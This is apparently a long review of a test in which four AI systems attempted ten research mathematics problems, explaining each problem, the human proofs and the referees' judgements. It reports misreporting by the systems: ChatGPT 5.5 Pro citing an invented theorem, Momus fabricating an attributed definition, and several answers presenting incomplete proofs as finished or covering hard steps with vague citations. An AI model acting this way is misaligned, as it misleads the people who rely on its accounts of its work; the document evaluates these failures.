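That leaves the values up to 1/3. Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz gave a short argument for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is a whole number. They throw each weight at random into one of *k* boxes. The contents of the boxes add up to 1, so at least one box must contain 1/*k* or more. Each weight lands in a given box with probability 1/*k*, independently of the others, so the contents of that box behave exactly like the coin total for *p* = 1/*k*. If *q* is the probability that the box contains at least 1/*k*, then on average *kq* boxes do. There is always at least one such box, so *kq* is at least 1 and *q* is at least 1/*k*.

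Milojević and Sudakov extended this to other fractions *k*/*n*. Throw the weights into *n* boxes and pick *k* of the boxes at random. Their combined contents behave like the coin total for *p* = *k*/*n*. Then subtract 1/*n* from the contents of every box, which gives *n* numbers that sum to zero. The chosen boxes contain at least *k*/*n* exactly when their *k* numbers have a sum of at least zero. If *n* is at least 4*k*, the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture implies that the share of choices for which this happens is at least

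$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n}{k} = \frac{k}{n} = p,$$

which is the inequality the problem asks about. In June, the best general result on the conjecture was a theorem by Pokrovskiy that required *n* to be at least 10⁴⁶ times *k*. This is where the strange limit of 10⁻⁴⁶ comes from.

The full conjecture covers *p* up to 1/4. It cannot be extended all the way to 1/3, because its inequality fails for some lists of numbers when *n*/*k* is between 3 and about 3.15. But when there are many boxes, the lists that come from them consist almost entirely of the same negative number, because nearly all the boxes are empty. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that the inequality still holds for such lists, which would settle every *p* up to 1/3.

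ProofCouncil proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. When *k* is even, 2/*k* reduces to a fraction of the first kind, so the second case adds only 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, this family appears to be new.

| Values of *p* | Human proof | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2 | Fails | Fails |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Holds, by the earlier argument | Holds |
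| 2/7, 2/9, 2/11, … | Proved only below 10⁻⁴⁶ | Holds |
| All others up to 10⁻⁴⁶ | Holds | Open |
| All others between 10⁻⁴⁶ and 1/3 | Open | Open |

Neither proof covers *p* = 0.23, for example. The answers for 2/9 and 1/4, on either side of it, do not help, because a larger *p* raises both the total that the coins must reach and the probability with which they must reach it.

The human proof covers an unbroken but extremely short range of values, while ProofCouncil's answer covers many isolated values of ordinary size. It is hard to call either result better. But the human proof contains the more useful idea, because any progress on the conjecture carries over to the coin problem, as it did when Fan and Chen proved the conjecture in November. Their work also identifies the worst case for *p* up to 1/4, showing that the probability equals *p* only if the total reaches *p* whenever one particular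 coin lands heads and never when it lands tails. They used ChatGPT to check the proof and to help complete three small cases.

Even in June, using the connection would have given a gain of more than 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not recognise that its main tool, a "coloring criterion", is an instance of the conjecture after a trivial change of scale. Fan and Chen mention that earlier computer-assisted work had proved the conjecture's bound for *k* from 4 to 7 whenever *n* is at least 3*k* + 2. Putting those cases into the box argument gives *p* = 2/7 (as 4/14), 5/17, 3/10 and 7/23. The bound was also known for pairs, which gives 2/9, 2/11 and the rest. ProofCouncil's whole new family therefore follows from published cases of the conjecture.

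Also in November, Ling's *On Samuels' Conjecture* (2026) proved another conjecture that Milojević and Sudakov had connected to their question. The conjecture gives a lower bound on the probability that a random total stays below a threshold, but Problem 3 needs an upper bound, so the gap between 1/4 and 1/3 remains.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted the entire range up to 1/3, and the referees rejected both answers. Each relied on two lemmas that do not seem to be in the papers it cited. One lemma compared weighted sums with sums of equally weighted coins. The referees found a counterexample to UCLA's version, and a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would imply an open conjecture that is probably at least as hard as the one Fan and Chen later proved. Both answers aimed to show that the inequality holds up to 1/3 and otherwise only at 1/2 and 1. This may well be right,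 so they might have scored higher than ProofCouncil on a test that marked only final answers. Momus proved the case *p* = 1/*k* and conjectured that no other positive values work, but 2/7 is a counterexample.

ProofCouncil's passing answer to Problem 3 was only partial. If only complete answers count, the systems together solved six problems rather than seven, and ProofCouncil solved five rather than six, the same number as the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Credit for the missing answer to Problem 6 would put ProofCouncil ahead again. Later scores have the same ambiguity. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its harness, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems, but its answer to Problem 3 was also partial.

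### Problem 5: a heat equation with a spike

Imagine a flexible thread with both ends pinned at height zero. If *u*(*x*, *t*) is its height at position *x* and time *t*, Problem 5 describes its motion by

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + \delta_0(u) + \dot W.$$

The first term on the right comes from the ordinary heat equation and smooths the thread out. The last term is white noise, a random kick at every point and every moment, independent of all the others. The difficult middle term is a Dirac delta, an infinitely high and infinitely narrow spike with area 1. It pushes the thread upwards only where the thread's height is exactly zero.

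Bounebache and Zambotti (2011), in *A skew stochastic heat equation*, introduced this kind of equation and found an equilibrium for it, meaning a probability distribution over the thread's possible shapes that doesn't change over time. Without the push, the equilibrium is the Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero and is as likely to be above zero as below it. Labbé, Le Guerch and Zambotti (2026), in *From skew to reflected SPDEs*, give a formula for the effect of the push. The push multiplies the likelihood of each curve by a factor proportional to $e^{-2s}$, where *s* is the share of the curve that lies below zero. A curve entirely below zero is about 0.14 times as likely as its mirror image above. They also show that a stronger push makes negative stretches rarer but never eliminates them. The spike acts like a floor only in the limit of infinite strength.

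Problem 5 is to determine whether the equation has at most one equilibrium. If it had two, the thread's long-term behaviour could depend on its initial shape.

In the pre-registered statement, Jonathan Mattingly, one of the authors, listed the usual ways to prove uniqueness and explained that the spike is too irregular for them. One uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added push. The standard version requires the total of the squared push over the whole thread and period to be finite. If a bell curve of area 1 and width *ε* replaces the spike, its height is about 1/*ε*, so the area under its square is also about 1/*ε*, which grows without limit as the curve narrows.

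Another method needs the strong Feller property. Roughly, this means that after any amount of time, however short, the noise has blurred the starting shape enough that a small change to that shape hardly affects the probability of any event. Bounebache and Zambotti wrote that they could not prove this.

The human authors settled for a weaker property, the asymptotic strong Feller property, which requires the blurring only in the long run. To prove it, they had to control the spike, which they did using estimates from the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool developed by Khoa Lê. The lemma cuts a period into short pieces, estimates what happens in each piece given the past, and shows that the errors stay small when one joins the pieces. It helps because the noise keeps moving the thread away from zero, so the push accumulated over a period is much better behaved than the push at any one moment.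 Such estimates are not standard in work on equilibria. Mattingly wrote that the project needed "the right mix of people", since some had the idea for the uniqueness proof and others knew how to get the estimates.

ProofCouncil also used the sewing lemma, but differently. Its first lemma bounds the accumulated push tightly enough that the push can be treated as a small disturbance of the ordinary noisy heat equation, so an argument based on Girsanov's theorem becomes possible after all. That argument shows that at any fixed positive time, the distribution of the thread is absolutely continuous with respect to the Brownian bridge, meaning that any set of curves with probability zero for the bridge also has probability zero for the thread. Every equilibrium must then be concentrated on the same curves as the known one, and a classical argument rules out a second equilibrium.

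This intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the human one because it holds at every positive time, not only in the long run. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, though they would have liked a note on the first lemma's importance and definitions for some of the notation.

ProofCouncil's proof is probably the best mathematics that any system produced in the test, although the question contained a large hint. Solvers were referred to *Well-posedness of stochastic heat equation with distributional drift* (2020), by Athreya, Butkovsky, Lê and Mytnik, which relies on the stochastic sewing lemma, and were told to assume that its main results carry over. The hint showed that the lemma was relevant to this equation, but ProofCouncil still had to work out how it could help with equilibria, and the other three systems failed with the same hint.

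All three constructed the known equilibrium, which the problem did not ask for. The UCLA harness added a list of conditions that would imply uniqueness but could not show that the equation satisfied any of them. Momus disclosed similar gaps in its answer. The theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used as if it had no exceptions may come from Bounebache and Zambotti's paper, where the theorem is stated with the words "for all". Their proof handles the exceptional starting shapes by setting the relevant quantity to zero, so the statement is true for those shapes but gives no useful information about them. If this was the source, a human reader in a hurry could easily have made the same mistake.

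### Problem 2: the shortest paper Möbius band

A Möbius band is a strip of paper with its ends glued together after a half twist. Making one is impossible if the strip is very short relative to its width. In 1977 Halpern and Weaver conjectured a lower bound of √3, or about 1.73, on the length of a strip 1 unit wide, and Schwartz later proved it. According to Schwartz, the proof needs little more than undergraduate mathematics. It was hard to find because nobody knew how to use the topological condition (that the band closes up with a twist and does not pass through itself) in a problem about lengths.

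In Problem 2, each triangle has one edge along the border of the strip and two edges that cross it. Placing the strip in space must shorten the border edge and lengthen the other two. The task is to show that √3 is still the limit.

As in his earlier proof, Schwartz first finds a T-pattern. Here he uses a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a topological result about opposite points on a sphere. The pattern consists of the images in space of the two segments across the strip, *A* and *B*. The rest of the proof uses school geometry.

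Let *β* be the length of the band. Cutting the band along *A* and laying it flat gives a trapezoid of height 1. If *A* leans sideways by a distance *t*, its length is $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ and the two parallel sides have lengths *β* + *t* and *β* − *t*. In space, both slanted sides land on the same segment, the image of *A*. Each parallel side therefore becomes a path from one end of this segment to the other and passes through one end of *B*.

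Two perpendicular segments that do not cross can always be named so that *B* lies entirely on one side of the line through *A*. Since *B* is at least 1 long, its far end is at least 1 away from that line. A path that goes from one end of *A* to the other through such a point is at least as long as the two equal sides of an isosceles triangle with base $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ and height 1, which together measure $\sqrt{5+t^2}$. The other path is at least as long as *A* itself. Placing the band in space shortened its border, so if the longer side passes through the far end of *B*,

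$$\beta + t > \sqrt{5+t^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta - t > \sqrt{1+t^2}.$$

The first inequality gives *β* > $\sqrt{5+t^2}-t$, a bound that falls as *t* grows. The second gives *β* > $\sqrt{1+t^2}+t$, which rises. Both bounds equal √3 at *t* = 1/√3, so *β* must be greater than √3 whatever *t* is. If the shorter side passes through the far end instead, *β* must be greater than √5.

At the meeting point, the isosceles triangle is equilateral and corresponds to a strip folded flat into that shape. The folded strip does not count as a band because its layers lie on top of one another. The second half of the proof separates the layers slightly to produce bands with lengths as close to √3 as desired.

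ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all proved the lower bound in this way, mostly without crediting Schwartz. He had written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own, and none of the systems produced one. They did have to change his argument, because the published version relies on facts about smooth surfaces that keep all their lengths, and here the lengths change. The proof still works because the border gets shorter and the segments across it get longer, so equations in the original become inequalities in the required direction.

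The answers showed more originality in the second half. ProofCouncil built its bands from six triangles, which surprised the referees and impressed them once they had worked through the tangled notation. The UCLA harness took a smooth band from the literature and approximated it with triangles, which the editors found inelegant. ChatGPT did much the same, but its answer was better written. None of the answers included a drawing, although mathematicians in this field rely on drawings.

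Momus applied Schwartz's published theorem directly, a shortcut Schwartz had tried to block. The theorem covers only bands that keep their lengths, so Momus assumed what it had to prove.

### Problem 1: symmetries without a common description

Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman wanted an infinite structure in which each symmetry has an effective definition from some finite set of elements, but no single finite set works for all of them.

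Their example is what they call a "remix" of the rational numbers under addition. The rational numbers themselves do not work, because each of their symmetries multiplies every number by the same nonzero *q* and is therefore determined by where it sends the number 1. If 1 goes to *q*, for example, then 2/3 must go to the number whose triple is 2*q*. They had to alter the structure so that no finite set could play the role of 1. Logicians would normally build such an example in stages, ruling out one candidate set after another. The human proof avoids this and has a geometric motivation instead.

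The referees thought ProofCouncil's ideas were very similar to the human ones. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave similar answers, and both resembled a published technique by Turetsky that neither cited. ChatGPT's answer was the best written of the four, and perhaps slightly clearer than an average human solution. Momus tried to prove that no such structure exists, and spent most of its answer verifying a condition it did not need.

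### Problem 6: a vertex that does not split

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. Problem 6 builds one from a tree, a network without loops, whose vertices carry whole-number weights. Each vertex becomes a vector whose squared length is its weight. The inner product of two of these vectors is −1 if their vertices are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A vector is irreducible if it is not the sum of two nonzero lattice vectors that meet at an angle of 90 degrees or less. The task is to show that if exactly one vertex has a weight smaller than its number of neighbours, then at least one vertex has an irreducible vector.

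A vertex of weight 1 is always irreducible, because every nonzero vector in this lattice has a squared length of at least 1, so the sum of two at an angle of at most 90 degrees has a squared length of at least 2. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy showed that either the low-weight vertex is irreducible or the tree has a leaf (a vertex with one neighbour) of weight 1. They assumed that the low-weight vertex splits and worked out the consequences in the dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. There they combined the tree's structure with an estimate of lengths that goes back to the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff.

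ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found a complete proof with the same general strategy. One referee described it as the human solution "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The UCLA harness also found a complete proof, which another referee thought was routine to check but did little to explain why the result is true. Momus solved an easy case and ended with an unjustified claim that it had finished.

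### Problem 7: a space with a hollow inside

Sucharit Sarkar's problem starts with a word made of letters and their inverses in which everything cancels. Arcs, which may cross, connect each letter to a matching inverse. The possible drawings are the building blocks of a space. A drawing without crossings is a point. A drawing with one crossing is an edge, whose ends are the drawings produced by the two ways of removing the crossing. Two crossings give a square, three give a cube, and so on. Sarkar asked whether this space is always contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself.

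Sarkar and his co-authors took about an hour to prove that every loop in the space can shrink to a point. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres, gave up, looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

All four AI systems found counterexamples too. ProofCouncil showed that the space in its example is a sphere. Loops on a sphere can shrink to a point, but the sphere as a whole cannot, so this agrees with what the human authors had proved. The other systems calculated the space's homology, which shows that the space has a hollow but doesn't identify its overall shape. Referees thought ProofCouncil's approach was closest to what most topologists would choose, and it gave a stronger result.

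The problem suits machines because once somebody has a candidate, the rest is a finite calculation. It was the only problem Momus passed, despite notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect and phrases such as "it structurally mandates". The UCLA answer used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to guess its meaning before they could accept the proof.

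### Problem 9: what the coefficients count

The last of the seven problems concerns the coinvariant algebra, which can be built from several sets of *n* variables each. A power series records the algebra's size. When mathematicians expand this series in standard polynomials, the coefficients are never negative, which suggests that they count something.

The simplest coefficients are well known and count the arrangements of the numbers 1 to *n* in which a given number of pairs are in the wrong order. For *n* = 3 and one such pair, the coefficient is 2, for the arrangements 132 and 213. Each coefficient belongs to a diagram of boxes, and in these simple cases the diagram is a single row. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer asked for a description of the coefficients when the diagram is a hook, which is a row and a column that meet at a corner.

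The human proof uses a trick from Lentfer's doctoral research to find the hook coefficients by studying only one set of ordinary variables and one set of anticommuting ones, for which *xy* = −*yx*. The proof then uses a method by Sagan and Swanson to cancel positive terms against negative ones, which leaves a list of objects to count.

Three systems passed, each with a different description, and none matched the human one. ProofCouncil counted certain ordered set partitions, which are ways of dividing the numbers 1 to *n* into groups and putting the groups in order. The referees thought its description was the nicest of the AI answers, and simpler but more contrived than the human one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also used ordered set partitions but attached two extra numbers to each. The UCLA harness counted pairs made up of a permutation and a largely unrelated partition, and it missed a paper that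 would have shortened its proof. Momus described a strategy that might lead to a formula but did not find one.

### New arguments and adapted ones

Abouzaid and colleagues single out Problems 3, 5 and 9 for novel AI arguments that differed from the human proofs. Problem 5 is the strongest example, because the question had a single right answer and ProofCouncil found a different proof of it with a stronger intermediate result. On Problem 3, ProofCouncil's new values were a modest addition that could have been obtained from published results. On Problem 9, any correct counting rule answered the question, so different rules were to be expected.

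Difference from the human proof is also a poor measure of originality. On Problem 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the same general strategy as Greene and McCoy, but they had not published it and knew of little literature on the underlying conjecture. The closest paper, which McCoy had co-written, used a very different argument. Unless some forgotten source contains the idea, the model found it independently. That seems a greater achievement than finding a new description for Problem 9, even though the result looks less original.

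Problem 2 is the clearest adaptation among the seven. Problem 1 is harder to classify because the UCLA and ChatGPT answers resemble Turetsky's work, but nobody can tell from the text whether they drew on it. A model may reproduce an idea from its training data without any sign of it, so the referees' judgements of novelty are less certain than their judgements of correctness.

The human proofs also rely heavily on existing ideas. Milojević and Sudakov combined a known argument about boxes with a known conjecture, and the human proof of Problem 5 uses estimates from another field. ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 5 also combines existing ideas. Mattingly had looked for the two skills it needed in different people, but only one of them was missing from the literature. Lemmas of this size often require no more originality than a new combination of familiar tools.

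## The three problems that no system solved

No system passed Problem 4, 8 or 10, although the four systems together spent about $3,900 on them, 43% of the test's total cost. None had the idea needed to solve Problem 4. On Problems 8 and 10, some had a workable plan but did not carry out its hardest step. All three "major revisions" grades in the test went to answers of this kind.

### Problem 4: wrapping one box over another

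Larry Guth's problem concerns two four-dimensional boxes, *R* and *S*, and a map that wraps *R* over *S*. The map sends the boundary of *R* to the boundary of *S* and covers *S* once overall, counting layers that fold back as negative. It may bend and stretch *R* but must not enlarge the area of any surface inside. Lengths can still grow, since a map that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other three tenfold enlarges no area.

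Such a map cannot enlarge volume either, so *R* must have at least the volume of *S*. Guth asked for a proof of a stronger restriction. Write the side lengths in increasing order, as *R*₁ to *R*₄ and *S*₁ to *S*₄. The claim is that there is a constant *k*, the same for all boxes, such that if *R*₁ is at most *kS*₁, then

$$R_3R_4 > k\,S_3S_4 \quad\text{or}\quad \operatorname{vol}(R) > k\sqrt{S_3/S_2}\;\operatorname{vol}(S).$$

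Here vol is the volume, the product of the four side lengths. So either the largest face of *R* is roughly as big as that of *S*, or *R* must have extra volume. If *S* measures 1 × 1 × 100 × 100, its volume is 10,000. Ignoring the constant, *R* must then have a face of area 10,000 or a volume of 100,000.

Mathematicians had already solved an easier version, in which one may discard part of *R* before mapping it. Guth's main new idea was a way to tell the two versions apart. He takes a flat two-dimensional rectangle inside *S* and considers the surface in *R* that maps to it. Removing the rectangle from *S* leaves a space that other shapes can wrap around, and certain integrals measure how the map wraps around it. Because the map enlarges no areas, these integrals show that any three-dimensional region bounded by the surface has a large volume. An earlier result about boxes then implies that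 the surface has a large area. Parallel rectangles in *S* come from separate surfaces in *R*, so if all these surfaces are large, *R* must be large too.

ProofCouncil got furthest. The first half of its answer goes beyond the published literature, and a referee recognised some of Guth's ideas in it, "but not the most novel idea in the solution". The answer then reduces the problem to a complicated inequality and stops, with a clear statement that the main result is not proved. The referees saw no reason to think the inequality is true or easier to prove than the original statement. One of them still recommended major revisions, and the other recommended rejection, according to a table in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

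The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Its answer spent a lot of space on an estimate of the volume needed to fill in a surface. Guth's proof contains this estimate too, but the UCLA answer never used it.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that is essentially the problem itself. Its answer calls this a "Quoted Theorem" and attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*, an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such statement. In a referee's words, the answer then "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". The reference looks credible because it gives an author, a title and an exact proposition number, and Guth is the person one would expect to have proved such a result. But anyone who opens the paper can find the mistake, so it is much easier to catch than the misquoted theorem in the same system's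 answer to Problem 5.

Momus went wrong on the first page, with two inequalities that a simple check refutes. Multiplying every length in both boxes by the same number *c* does not affect whether a suitable map exists, so both sides of any correct inequality must grow at the same rate. In Guth's statement, areas grow by a factor of *c*² on both sides and volumes by *c*⁴. In Momus's inequalities, the left side grows by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so they fail for some choice of *c*. A referee gave Momus credit for seeming to notice that it had made a mistake.

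### Problem 8: a tropical version of "perpendicular"

In three-dimensional space, every line through the origin is perpendicular to exactly one plane through the origin. Swapping each line with its perpendicular plane reverses inclusion. If a line lies in a plane, the line perpendicular to that plane lies in the plane perpendicular to the original line. Swapping twice brings back the original. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked about a similar swap in tropical geometry.

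Their question starts from a matroid. A finite list of vectors gives a matroid, which records which subsets are independent but not the vectors' lengths or angles. Other matroids follow the same rules without coming from vectors. In a matroid that comes from vectors, a "flat" is a subset that contains every listed vector in its span. Flats play the role of lines and planes. In some matroids, the flats can be swapped with one another in a way that reverses inclusion, as happens when each subspace is replaced by the subspace perpendicular to it.

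Tropical geometry replaces addition with taking the minimum, and multiplication with addition. Its counterpart of a line or plane is a tropical linear space, which one can specify by giving a number to each subset of a fixed size. For pairs chosen from {1, 2, 3, 4}, the rule is that the smallest of the three sums

$$\mu(12)+\mu(34),\qquad \mu(13)+\mu(24),\qquad \mu(14)+\mu(23)$$

must occur at least twice. If the pairs 12 and 34 get the number 1 and the other pairs get 0, the sums are 2, 0 and 0, which is allowed. If 12 and 34 get −1 instead, the sums are −2, 0 and 0, which is not. A similar rule determines when one tropical linear space lies inside another.

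The Dressian is the set of all tropical linear spaces of a given size. *Three lectures on tropical algebra* (2026) introduces it along with these definitions. Payne and Wang consider the "relative" Dressian of a matroid, which is the set of all tropical linear spaces inside the one that the matroid defines. Each flat corresponds to a member of the relative Dressian. The problem is whether a swap of the flats always extends to a swap of the whole relative Dressian.

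It does. The human proof describes each space in the family by a function on a lattice, here a system of flats ordered by inclusion, so that the swap can act on the function. The next step is to verify that the swapped function still describes a tropical linear space.

Momus tried to prove that the answer was no. All the other attempts had problems with the verification. The UCLA harness came closest. The referees found major gaps or explanations they could not follow in two of its lemmas, but thought an expert could complete the proof with substantial effort. ProofCouncil presented it as a known fact that its formula describes a flag, a sequence of tropical linear spaces each inside the next.

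The referees were right not to take this on trust, because flags of tropical spaces can behave differently from ordinary ones. In ordinary geometry, a plane inside a four-dimensional space always lies in some three-dimensional space between the two. Eur (2026), in *Partial flags of tropical linear spaces may not complete*, gives a tropical example in which nothing fits in between. Eur sorts the three-element subsets into three types and calls the smallest numbers that an intermediate space would give to each type *x*, *y* and *z*. The rules for inclusion require

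$$x \ge \min(y+1,\,z+2),\qquad z\ge x-1,\qquad y\ge z+1.$$

The last two make both *y* + 1 and *z* + 2 at least *x* + 1, so *x* would have to be at least *x* + 1. The example settled a question Wang had asked. ChatGPT-6 Astra found it five months after the June systems failed on Wang's other problem.

### Problem 10: algebras combined along a graph

A von Neumann algebra is a collection of operators, roughly infinite matrices, that is closed under addition, multiplication and a certain kind of limit. A graph product combines several of these algebras, one for each vertex of a graph. If an edge joins two vertices, their operators commute, meaning that their order in a product does not matter. Otherwise they have no such relation. If the graph has no edges, the result is the free product.

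Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli's problem has two main conditions. First, the graph must be irreducible, meaning that its vertices cannot be split into two groups with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other. A path of four vertices is irreducible, but a square is not, because each pair of opposite corners is joined to both of the other corners. Second, each vertex algebra must contain a "trace-zero unitary", which rules out algebras that are too small or lopsided. An algebra that describes a coin toss meets this condition only if the coin is fair.

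*On the structure of graph product von Neumann algebras* (2024) had already proved a related property under nearly the same conditions, for graphs with two vertices at least three steps apart. Roughly speaking, the property is that only multiples of the identity come close to commuting with everything in the graph product. Problem 10 is to prove another property, called proper proximality.

This notion comes from group theory. Roughly, a group is properly proximal if there is no way of averaging over its directions to infinity that stays the same when the group moves those directions around. The simplest example is the group of words in the letters *a* and *b* and their inverses, where a letter cancels only against its own inverse. Its directions to infinity are the infinite words. Suppose an unchanging average existed, and let *p*(*a*) be the share that it gives to words beginning with *a*.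 Putting *a*⁻¹ in front of those words cancels the *a* and produces exactly the words that do not begin with *a*⁻¹. This gives

$$p(a)=1-p(a^{-1}) \quad\text{and likewise}\quad p(b)=1-p(b^{-1}).$$

The four shares would add up to 2, but every infinite word begins with exactly one of the four letters, so the shares must add up to 1.

Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang, who wrote the human proof, extend this trick to graph products. They pick a vertex and cut the algebra into two pieces. The first comes from the vertex and its neighbours, and the second from all the vertices except that one. The two pieces share the part that comes from the neighbours alone. *Graph products of operator algebras* (2014), by Caspers and Fima, shows that gluing the pieces along this shared part gives back the whole algebra. The trick then works, except that it gives no control inside the first piece.

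Doing this for every vertex leaves only the part that is not controlled at any vertex. The harder half of the proof shows that this remainder is negligible by studying the words on which the algebra acts. The authors had warned in their pre-registered statement that the published argument for groups does not carry over directly. For example, a type of map into the compact operators (the "negligible" ones) that is common for groups does not exist for von Neumann algebras.

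ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both had a sound overall plan. ChatGPT did not prove the two lemmas its plan depended on. A referee agreed that the approach works, but wrote that this is "by no means obvious or routine". ProofCouncil left an ingredient out of a definition it needed, and a referee found the calculations that followed confusing and unjustified.

The other two systems did not really engage with the problem. The UCLA harness's answer failed "to meet even the most basic standards of rigor", according to one referee, and did not address the question. Momus made up a definition of proper proximality and attributed it to a paper that predates the concept, at least for algebras this general.

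### Routine steps in full, hard steps in a sentence

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 shows a pattern that Abouzaid and colleagues describe as a recurring theme of the referees' reports. The answer was mostly lucid and covered the easy material at length, but it had only one vague paragraph on the most important step. There, ChatGPT claimed that the step followed from standard arguments, which are not sufficient, and cited several important works in the field that have no bearing on it. Problem 4 is the extreme case, because the step that ChatGPT replaced with a citation to an invented theorem was the entire problem.

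Correct answers sometimes showed this pattern too. The UCLA harness's passing answer to Problem 9 justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". On Problem 7, which all four systems solved, every answer explained standard facts at unnecessary length and left out some of the less standard arguments. The referees could fill those gaps themselves, but not the gaps in the answers to Problem 8. The systems did not always skip the hard part. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 opens with the most difficult estimate and proves it in full.

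This habit suggests that it is better to read an AI proof's long calculations only after checking any short paragraph that appeals to "standard arguments" or to several citations at once.

### Who admitted a gap

An incomplete answer is much less harmful if it is labeled as incomplete. Among the 12 answers to these three problems, the official report describes a clear admission of incompleteness only in ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4. ProofCouncil presented its faulty proof of Problem 8 as finished, although it had the same instructions to list open gaps. Such instructions help only with gaps the system has noticed, and on Problem 8 its critic had accepted the proof.

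The weaker systems were at least as candid about their failures as the stronger ones. Momus labeled its answer to Problem 2 as partial, and both Momus and the UCLA harness acknowledged large gaps in their answers to Problem 5. Momus also labeled its answer to Problem 9 as partial, but wrote much of it as if it were complete. The editors' summaries mention no such admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failed answers. This may be partly because its prompt told it not to return without a complete proof.

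### What predicted failure

The time that people needed was a poor guide. The authors gave a usable figure for six problems:

| Problem | Human time, according to the authors | Systems that passed | Cheapest passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A few hours | 4 of 4 | $13 |
| 1 | Several days | 3 of 4 | $13 |
| 4 | Two weeks at a third of his working time | None | – |
| 10 | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | None | – |
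| 5 | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 | $313 |
| 6 | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 | $11 |

The two problems that took their authors the least time were also easy for the systems, but for the other problems, the authors' times did not match the difficulty for the systems. Problem 6 took its authors the longest, 4–5 months, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it with one $11 query. Those months included work on a larger conjecture, but even if the test problem accounted for only a tenth of the time, it would have taken about two weeks, as long as Problem 10, which no system solved.

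Payne and Wang's forecast for Problem 8 was better. They gave an AI a 60–70% chance of succeeding on the earlier steps and a 40–50% chance of verifying the swap. If the second estimate assumes success on the earlier steps, their forecast implies a 24–35% chance of a complete proof. Three of the four systems used the same main model, so their failures are far from independent, and it is not very surprising that all four failed. Payne and Wang also correctly predicted which step would cause the most trouble.

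Williams suggested that the unsolved problems were further from the published literature. This fits Problem 4, and also Problems 1 and 2, where similar arguments were already known and three systems passed. It fits poorly with Problem 6, which was solved despite having little literature, and with Problem 10, whose proof is modelled on a published one. A similar known proof probably helps most when it can be adapted almost step by step. In Problem 2, the systems mainly had to turn equations into inequalities, whereas Problem 10 needed new technical work where groups and algebras differ.

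Johannes Schmitt, who led the ProofCouncil team, told Castelvecchi that the systems sometimes missed "one more critical and unexpected idea" and sometimes had the right approach but could not carry through all the details. The article does not match these explanations to particular problems. Judging by the referee reports, the first fits Problem 4 and the second fits Problems 8 and 10, although "details" understates what was missing, because on both problems the missing step was most of the difficulty.

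The authors' descriptions of where the difficulty lay were more informative than their time estimates. For Problem 1, they wrote that the verification is elementary once one has the pattern of the argument, and Sarkar had said much the same of Problem 7. Schwartz called the solution to Problem 2 self-contained. Most or all of the systems passed these three problems, but for Problems 8 and 10 the authors expected the execution to be hard. Problem 5 is an exception, since its authors also warned of technical trouble and ProofCouncil still solved it. Problem 6, with its "several subtle steps", is another. With only ten problems, it is also easy to find a pattern after the fact.

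A later experiment gives some support to Schmitt's distinction. In September 2026, the harness Ansatz, running on the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol without web access, attempted the June problems. It reported proofs of Problems 8 and 10 in less than 45 minutes each. On Problem 4, it failed in a first run of almost six hours. It succeeded only after the operator forced it to consult another model call about strategy and then let it continue for up to two more hours. Of four reduced versions of the harness, all solved Problem 8, two solved Problem 10 and none solved Problem 4. More work and a better model seem to have been enough to supply the details missing for Problems 8 and 10, while the idea missing for Problem 4 was harder to find.

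However, a language model accepted these proofs, and no expert graded them. ProofCouncil's critic had also accepted a proof of Problem 8, so Ansatz's quick success on that problem could mean that its verifier overlooked a similar gap.

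## Missing and false citations

The referees found fault with the citations in 23 of the 39 answers, including 11 of the 17 that passed. Abouzaid and colleagues label a citation "missing" if the answer left out a relevant work it should have cited, and "incorrect" if the citation was wrong, did not support the claim or was invented. A dash in the table means that the referees flagged nothing.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
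|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Missing | Missing | – |
| 2 | Missing | Missing | Incorrect | – |
| 3 | Missing | Incorrect | Incorrect | Missing |
| 4 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | Missing | Missing | Both | Missing |
| 6 | No answer | – | Missing | – |
| 7 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | Incorrect | – | Incorrect | – |
| 9 | Missing | Both | Both | Both |
| 10 | Incorrect | – | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Flagged | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

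Sorting the answers by result shows that the two faults tend to occur in different places:

| | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | Nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
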